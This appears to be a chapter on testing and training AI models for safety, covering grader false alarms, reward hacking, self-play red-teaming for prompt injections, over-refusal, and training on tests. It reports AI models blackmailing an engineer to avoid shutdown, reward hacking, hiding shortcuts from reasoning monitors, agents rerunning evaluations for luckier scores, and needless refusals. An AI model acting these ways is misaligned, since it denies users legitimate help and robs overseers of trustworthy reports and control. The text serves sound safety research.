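The graders flagged 9.1% of the 3,417 variants whose originals the models had refused, and people confirmed 0.56% of the variants as real failures. If those were all the real failures, the false-alarm rate *f* was about 8.6%. With the same *f*, a model that failed half the time would have a flagged share of about 54%, and more than nine in ten flags would be correct. As models improve, false alarms make up more of the flags. Halving a 0.56% failure rate would lower the flagged share only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

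This also affects comparisons between models. The graders flagged 11.5% of eligible variants for GPT-5.5 and 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, but people confirmed 11 failures for GPT-5.5 and eight for Claude, too few to tell the models apart.

Repeating the tests would not have exposed the false alarms, because a model will keep answering a harmless question and a grader that misjudges one answer will probably misjudge the next. When Moshood and colleagues ran each flagged variant four more times, the graders again marked about 80% of the replies as compliant.

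Testers have to check the flagged test cases directly, because a random sample of all the cases can look sound even when most of the flags are false. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged ones had. Models usually answer harmless requests, so the few variants that had become harmless were much more likely to be flagged.

The true number of failures could also be higher than 19, because nobody reviewed the replies that the graders passed. If 1% of those 3,105 cases were real failures, the graders would have missed 31, more than the 19 that people confirmed. Reviewing a random sample of passes as well as the flagged replies would give an estimate of how often the graders miss real failures and how often they flag acceptable replies.

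### Passing every time

Invariance tests and repeated runs can show weaknesses that ordinary accuracy hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines both in a suite of 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that require the same skill.

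The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

and the score for the family is the product of this number over its four questions. One wrong answer among the 24 cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

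| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

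The variants found failures that repeating a single version of each question would often have missed. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong but made few errors on the other three.

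Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual mistakes than with mistakes on text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

A few failures were over-refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although every question was harmless, and these refusals alone lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

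The suite includes only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so it concentrates on known weak points, and these numbers don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The strict score also has no human equivalent, because the four people tested each answered the original questions only once and weren't given the variants. They got 91% right, less than the best models' accuracy on a single try.

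Grading was much more reliable than in the study of system cards. An AI model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% as possibly correct. Most of the questions have short, definite answers, while deciding whether a reply complies with a harmful request takes judgement. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

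Writing good questions was harder. After the researchers removed those that people found difficult, 251 question families remained. A detailed audit then eliminated 115 of them for reasons including ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that had changed the task. These were simple questions written with care, so an unaudited suite probably contains many faulty cases.

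### What makes a suite valid

A suite supports a claim about a model's safety only if it covers the behaviour in the claim. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety test suites and found that only 34% stated which risks they covered. About 81% tested only for known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers, 33 suites searched for new examples of risks that researchers already partly understood, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A developer with a written specification can find gaps by marking each rule as tested or untested, as Moshood and colleagues did, but this won't reveal a danger that the specification omits.

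Developers need to test the suite's grader on replies that people have already judged. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the grading model and its instructions, since a small change to either can alter the results. Without this record, a developer who updates the grader between two versions of a model can't tell whether the grader or the model caused a change in the score.

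The cases should also resemble the use the developer wants to know about. About 89% of the suites used fixed data and 68% tested only one message and one reply, although people often hold long conversations with chatbots. Even realistic cases need weighting if the aim is to estimate how often users will meet a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in a public collection of chats, so the estimated failure rates were about 1 in 100,000 of all queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity.

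This calculation assumes that the test requests in each category resemble what users ask, and it ignores severity. A rare failure in a conversation about suicide may matter more than many rude jokes. Only 36 of the 210 suites distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

### What people still do

Language models can now write tests, vary them and grade the replies, but people still have to decide what the right behaviour is. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners who build products on language models and who described doing this informally. In one team, three developers tried about 100 queries in a session of an hour or two, and finalised the system's instructions if the results looked good. Another team could manage a full human review only about once a month.

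Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns such spot checks into a growing suite. A language model proposes requests that the current instructions may handle badly. The user marks each reply as right or wrong and gives a reason for each wrong one. Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses a question about credit scores because the customer also mentioned applying for jobs. The user might write that the chatbot should answer such questions whatever else the customer mentions. The tool then generates three similar requests so the user can check whether the reason holds in other cases. The tool adds all the labelled cases to the suite and reruns it whenever the instructions change.

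To test how well the tool finds difficult cases, the researchers simulated four users, each with a different fixed content moderation policy. About 64% of the cases the tool proposed were real failures under the user's policy, compared with 50% for a model asked to make the target fail and 3% for one asked for typical requests. Each run produced only five cases per user, and real people are less consistent than fixed rules. In a separate study, 16 people built larger suites and wrote more detailed instructions with the tool than with a simpler version.

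The written reasons are useful beyond the case that prompted them. Two people may reject the same reply for different reasons, and the difference becomes clear only when they judge similar cases. People's standards also change as they see more replies, so early labels may need revising. The tool's automated grader uses the user's earlier labels as examples. The user can overrule any of its verdicts, but a mistaken label left in the suite can affect how the grader judges later versions.

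## Turning failed tests into training data and rewards

Suppose a case in the online shop's test suite fails because the assistant gives Ben Ana's address when he asks for it in Portuguese. To fix the model itself, the shop has to turn this failure into something a training algorithm can use, such as an answer to copy, a comparison between two answers or a score. The shop can also train a second model to look for more failures.

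### An answer to copy

The simplest method is to write the reply that the assistant should have given and train the model to imitate it. Training makes each word of the new reply more likely after Ben's request. But one good reply doesn't identify what was wrong with the old one, so the model may learn to protect other customers' data, to refuse all requests for addresses, or to refuse requests in Portuguese. The shop should therefore also train on the harmless twin, in which Ana asks for her own address and gets it.

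Training a model only to imitate good replies may also have a weaker effect than training it with a score. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one model to imitate ideal replies. They trained another the same way but also rewarded it for following safety rules. The first model became moderately safer, but less so than the second.

### A preferred answer and a rejected one

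The shop could instead pair the bad reply with a better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score the preferred reply above the rejected one. They then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Since the reward model learns from the differences between replies, the rejected ones matter as much as the preferred ones.

Mu and colleagues trained a model on human ratings, and it refused every harmless request in their evaluation while getting a "perfect" score for safety. Annotators had rated four replies to each request, but only a third of the harmless requests had a low-rated refusal among their replies. As a result, the reward model was trained on three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data, but that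 was enough to cause the problem. The researchers added a bad refusal to the examples for every harmless request and trained a second model, which no longer refused everything.

Raters' assumptions can also influence the reward. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies that gave people at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

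### A score from a program or a rubric

For the shop's failed case, the program that searches replies for Ana's address could also supply the reward, giving 1 if the address is absent and 0 if it is present. But gibberish would also earn a reward of 1. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, can require the reply to withhold the address, be in Portuguese and offer help with Ben's own orders. A language model usually grades the reply against the rubric.

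Mu and colleagues used this approach to correct a reward model that measured only helpfulness. They broke OpenAI's safety rules into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward was

*R* = *R*ₕ + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

where *R*ₕ is the helpfulness score, each φ is mostly a grader's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and each *w* is a weight. The researchers chose the weights so that, as far as possible, a better reply would score at least one point more than a worse one. They needed people to label only 518 replies, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

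Researchers who didn't know which model had written each reply then compared three models:

| What the reward was based on | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings, after the correction | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules avoided most of the needless refusals but let through some harmful replies that the human ratings had prevented. Safety stayed about the same across graders of different sizes, but models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

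### How models learn to satisfy the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in the grader's scores tends to average out over many replies, but bias doesn't. If the grader favours long replies, for instance, the model can raise its score by writing longer replies of the same or lower quality, which researchers call reward hacking.

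Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that each had their own rubric. The model's reward was the weighted share of criteria that a grader marked as met. Three stronger models not used in training graded the same replies. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that all three stronger models rejected.

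With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Part of the rise could have happened without reward hacking, because once a model stops improving, more of its new credits will be grader errors. But by step 450 the medical model had also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, a separate test. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. The better grader made far fewer mistakes, but mostly of the same kinds, such as accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion.

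A better grader can't make up for something missing from the rubric. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the grader during training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's replies, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's replies covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests regularly grading replies with both the training grader and a stronger one. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one is more lenient, but a gap that widens during training is a sign of reward hacking. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

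### Rounds of attack and repair

All these methods need failures to learn from, and a single round of testing may not find enough. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, alternated between attacking a model and retraining it. The model was a filter that had to block the next sentence of a story if a character got hurt in it. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed, then GPT-3 paraphrased their examples, and finally the contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes. The researchers added the labelled examples from each round to the filter's training data.

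After three rounds, the average time contractors took to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The contractors did not know which version of the filter they were attacking, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the difference. An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement, because the filter let through only two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories both before and after the training. But some failures remained after the training, and the researchers, who searched differently from the contractors, found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

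*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human attackers with a language model. In each round, the attacking model wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target model answered them. One reward model scored the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. Successful attacks became training data for the attacker, and answers that scored high on both became examples for the target to imitate.

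The researchers measured the results with the same safety reward model and with human reviewers:

| Share of replies judged unsafe | Before training | After four rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% | about 85% |
| By people | 17.2% | 8.0% | about 54% |

Before training, the reward model flagged almost twice as many replies as people did, but afterwards it flagged far fewer than they did. The target model had imitated answers that this reward model approved, so it probably learned to give some unsafe replies that the reward model misses, as well as learning safer behaviour. The number of replies people flagged is therefore better evidence of the improvement, which was still large.

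Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still drew an unsafe reply, which left too little new training data. They thought further progress would need other attack methods or human red-teamers.

### Why a fixed set of attacks wears out

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks soon resists nearly all of them, and further training on them then adds little. The model may only have learned to recognise those attacks, as the defences that failed in the October 2025 study probably had. Ge and colleagues saw this with one automated method whose attacks looked unnatural. These attacks drew the most harmful replies in the first round but became much less effective after one round of training, which also did little to protect the model against harmful requests in ordinary language.

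A fixed attacker is little better, because it can keep sending the same kinds of attack after they have stopped working. An attacker that is also learning loses its reward when the defender learns to resist an attack, so it has to look for another.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe this as a game between an attacker *A*, which writes a prompt *x*, and a defender *D*, which writes a reply *y*. A reward model gives the exchange a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 for a harmful reply and 1 for a safe and helpful one. The objective is

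min over *A*, max over *D*, of E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

where E is the average over the prompts and replies that the two models produce. In words, the attacker tries to make the average score as low as possible while the defender tries to make it as high as possible. One side's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always average at least zero by refusing. If any prompt led to an average below zero, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

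This guarantee covers only what the reward model scores as harmful, and it assumes an exact equilibrium, which the researchers acknowledge real training is unlikely to reach. For prompts that the attacker doesn't use, the proof covers only the average score, so a rare harmful reply is still possible. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, since it never scores below zero.

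To discourage constant refusal, the researchers added harmless requests to the game. The attacker rewrote half of its starting requests to look dangerous while keeping them harmless, and earned a reward if the defender refused them. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, one model played both roles, so it learned both to write attacks and to defend against them.

Training both sides together made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while with Self-RedTeam no tactic exceeded 30%. It usually improved the defence too. Qwen2.5-14B originally gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak collection. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and Self-RedTeam to 37.2%. On another set of jailbreaks, the rate of harmful replies was just over 10% with either method. Attackers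 that adapted over several messages still beat the Self-RedTeam version of this model in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI used the same idea on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, mainly for prompt injections. Each pass through the training loop has seven steps:

1. The system picks a scenario, made up of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defending models.
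2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as one search result or the body of an e-mail, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the final attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns zero.
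5. The system inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the validity check, GPT-Red could succeed by changing things that a real attacker could not control. Some scenarios also limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. An image attack may have to preserve the facts that the defender needs for its original task, because without them the defender would fail even if it resisted the attack.

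The defender has to finish its task as well as resist the attack, so the game is usually not zero-sum. If the defender ignores a malicious e-mail but also abandons the user's request, neither side succeeds. This discourages the defender from stopping work whenever something looks suspicious.

Attackers can learn to exploit gaps in even a strict check. In tasks where a program decided whether the defender had broken a rule, OpenAI found that attacking models often looked for ambiguities in the rule or the program, so a defender could lose points for a reasonable reply. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. OpenAI also rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to rework it, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply.

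In a controlled experiment with smaller defenders, OpenAI compared self-play with training against two kinds of fixed attacker, one of which could test and revise its attacks. Defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to attacks kept out of training. This is better evidence for self-play than comparing successive products, which differ in many other ways.

### One defender and many

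In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of similar attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat what works, as the question-writing models did, until the defender learns to resist it.

Suppose instead that there are three defenders, each with a different weakness. An attack designed for one defender works 90% of the time on that model and 5% of the time on the others. If the attacker always uses the same attack, it succeeds about 33% of the time on average. If it works out which defender it is facing and chooses the matching attack, it succeeds 90% of the time. The attacker now gets more reward by learning several attacks and when to use each one.

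OpenAI saw signs of this in an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the other eight, so GPT-Red had learned to tailor them to particular defenders. OpenAI gives no figures for the runs with one defender, so we can't tell how much of the extra variety came from adding defenders. Self-RedTeam produced fairly varied attacks with only one defender, perhaps because the attacker had to rewrite thousands of different requests and lost reward when it changed their intent.

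### What the training did for GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red finished its own training before generating prompt injections for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in this loop. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that users don't have access to its skill at writing attacks.

OpenAI held back several kinds of test from this training. It measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked on a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each broad area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6's defense success rate on these withheld sets ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

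These results show that the training helped with attacks and tasks that GPT-5.6 had not seen. GPT-5.6 still failed between 11% and almost half of the time, although OpenAI says that some of the failures may be grading errors or ambiguous cases. OpenAI chose some of the attacks because they were unusually strong, so these figures don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. The stronger half also came from the same attacker as the training data, so it tests resistance to harder versions of familiar attacks better than resistance to entirely new ones.

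OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in its replica of the 2025 prompt injection contest. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, to below 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. That figure can't be compared directly with its 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI's announcement describes as a share of scenarios rather than attempts. OpenAI tested the models without the extra protections in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

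Attacks typed directly into the chat gave similar results. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in one especially difficult group, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also reran the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6 and, after correcting one grading mistake, found that none had succeeded.

OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the large improvement between releases may have come from other changes. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train several previous models, so comparing releases doesn't isolate the effect of training on such attacks.

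OpenAI also developed the model, the attacker and most of the tests, and ran the evaluation. It has good reasons to look for weaknesses in its own model, but both the training and the test could miss an attack that GPT-Red never learned to make. The human attacks came from outside, but they were stored attacks on other models. It would be a stronger check if an independent group attacked GPT-5.6 with a system that wasn't used to train it.

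GPT-5.6 became more resistant to prompt injections, but not safer in every other way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it was about as good as earlier models at avoiding forbidden content, except for gore, where the flagship version scored 0.71 on a deliberately difficult test, down from GPT-5.5's 0.80. In coding tasks, it was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, although this remained rare. OpenAI has since reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6, which it credits partly to new training techniques.

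### Measuring over-refusal

Training on failures can easily make a model too cautious, and even a small increase in needless refusals affects many people. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and new training stops all of those but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests. It will then refuse about ten more harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the harm is severe, but to decide, a developer needs to know both how many harmful requests the training stops and how many harmless ones it blocks.

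The usual check for unnecessary refusals is a second test suite of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written to look like attacks. A model that judges requests by alarming words or an unusual form will refuse many of these harmless requests.

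Training a model to avoid harmful replies can make it refuse almost all harmless requests too. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with another training method, LLM-LAT, on Llama-3.1-8B. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful replies, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam raised that share slightly, to about 95%.

One suite of harmless requests isn't enough, however. The Self-RedTeam version of Llama complied with 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.4% for the original. Without a private reasoning step before answering, it complied with only 52.8%. Mu and colleagues found a similar difference between suites. Their model trained on human safety ratings refused 4.5% of the XSTest requests they used, but 15.6% of the harmless requests in their own evaluation, many of which were close to the limits of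 OpenAI's rules.

Developers can also adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness during training. Mu and colleagues made a model safer but less helpful, or the reverse, by changing the ratio of requests it should refuse to requests it should answer. Adding their written rules to the overcautious reward model raised the share of harmless requests that a medium-sized model answered from about 75% to 92%, but made that model slightly less safe.

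OpenAI used dedicated tests to measure over-refusal in GPT-5.6. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and attributes the security gains to better resistance to malicious instructions, not to refusing legitimate requests. The announcement gives no figures for over-refusal, so readers can't compare any increase in over-refusal with the improvement in security.

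Filters outside the model can also block harmless requests. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but can also interfere with harmless use. Affected users can retry their request on a less capable model.

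## Does training on a test fix the fault or only the score?

Training a model on a test's cases, or on close copies of them, usually raises its score on that test. The improvement may carry over to situations nobody tested, or it may be limited to the kind of case in the training data, and the test score looks the same either way. In 2026 Anthropic compared the two outcomes directly by trying to fix one fault with training data that resembled the test and with data that didn't.

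### Anthropic's fictional dilemmas

The fault first appeared when Anthropic tested models in fictional workplace scenarios. Models were given a goal, some tools and a chance to reach the goal by doing something wrong, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of this kind, on blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. Researchers call these tests honeypots because each gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

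The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios built like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Every example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation as the test, yet the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

They then improved the replies by giving the model extra instructions when generating the examples, such as to work openly and within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant more often explained what was wrong with the unethical option, which it had often just ignored before. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

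The last set of training data was quite different. In these chats, a user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice, so it has no tools and does not face the dilemma itself.

| Training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
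| Test-like scenarios, with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The honeypots can't distinguish the last two rows, but an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, did. The model trained on advice did best overall on that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios lowered the honeypot score without reducing misbehaviour on the assessment. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

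The advice may not have worked just because it was unlike the test. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, compared with 3% after training on test-like scenarios with good reasoning, though that training set was about ten times as large. The quality of the replies therefore matters a lot. The researchers also compared many versions of the training data on the honeypots, so the best versions' honeypot scores are probably slightly inflated, and the audit results are better evidence.

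Kutasov and colleagues think the fault came from a gap in Claude's earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text, including science fiction. Several results support this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

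### Narrow faults and broad ones

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on tests sensible for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. In that case the test measures nearly everything the developer wants to fix. The blackmail test, which involves a fictional engineer, matters because it indicates how a model might behave in many situations that nobody has written down. If a model is trained on close copies of the test, its score can stop indicating how it behaves in those other situations. They call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

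The method used earlier for clean test results can also be used to calculate this loss. Suppose a model has the broad fault and misbehaves in 22% of honeypots. It has less than a 1% chance of passing 20 independent ones, so a clean run is strong evidence that the fault is absent. Now suppose the developer trains it on similar honeypots until it misbehaves in only 1% of them, while the fault persists elsewhere. It now has about an 82% chance of passing all 20, so a clean run has lost nearly all its value as evidence that the fault is absent.

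A developer often won't know in advance which kind of fault a model has. When the online shop's assistant gives Ana's address to Ben in Portuguese, the cause might be too little training in Portuguese or a weakness in tracking whose data is whose. One way to find out is to train on the Portuguese cases and then test something else, such as whether the assistant reveals Ana's data while summarising a spreadsheet.

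### Ten faults and ten withheld tests

Training to improve a test score can produce broader gains when there are several tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that used this approach on ten faults in small open models. Five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks (standard test suites), and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model rejected any method that used benchmark data for training.

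For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together before taking a root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

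The researchers also kept one test per fault that the agents never heard of. How different it was from the others varied a good deal, as these five examples show:

| Fault | Tests the agents worked on | Withheld test | What was new in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Another family of jailbreaks and another kind of grader |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | The model acts as an agent with tools |
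| Deception | MASK | DeceptionBench | A different incentive to deceive |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Part of PrivaCI-Bench | A regulation missing from the other tests |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Part of MACHIAVELLI | Other games from the same collection |

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the withheld test. The researchers then ran an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

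Beating the untrained model is a low bar. The researchers also used the withheld tests to choose which methods to audit, so they treat Petri, which played no part in that choice, as the real test. Still, this is good evidence that improvement on a varied set of tests can generalise. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with test-like scenarios.

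The training lowered instruction-following scores for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but with 200 test prompts, their check could rule out only a collapse and could miss a drop of 11 points or more.

Choosing the best of many test scores also overstates how well a model performs, even if nobody trains on the questions. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical fault, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many noisy scores will be too high. Suppose 150 versions of a model would all pass 80% of cases in the long run, and a developer tests each on 200 cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the best version will typically score around 87%. Some of the agents exploited this by rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier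 score. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved such reruns.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, and the 65% was measured with Petri too, so only a different audit could show how far the improvement extends.

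### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Training can also spoil the evidence developers use to spot a fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to this reasoning.

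Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

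Judged by the model's reasoning, the training seemed to have cut shortcuts by more than half. If shortcuts actually rose by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. This was one small run, separate from any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second such incident at the company. Written reasoning works as a withheld test only if developers keep it out of the reward, which evidently takes more care than it seems to.

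### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. It is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, but dangerous if the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. For example, a homework tutor might give only hints when a question looks like one the school uses to test it, and full answers the rest of the time.

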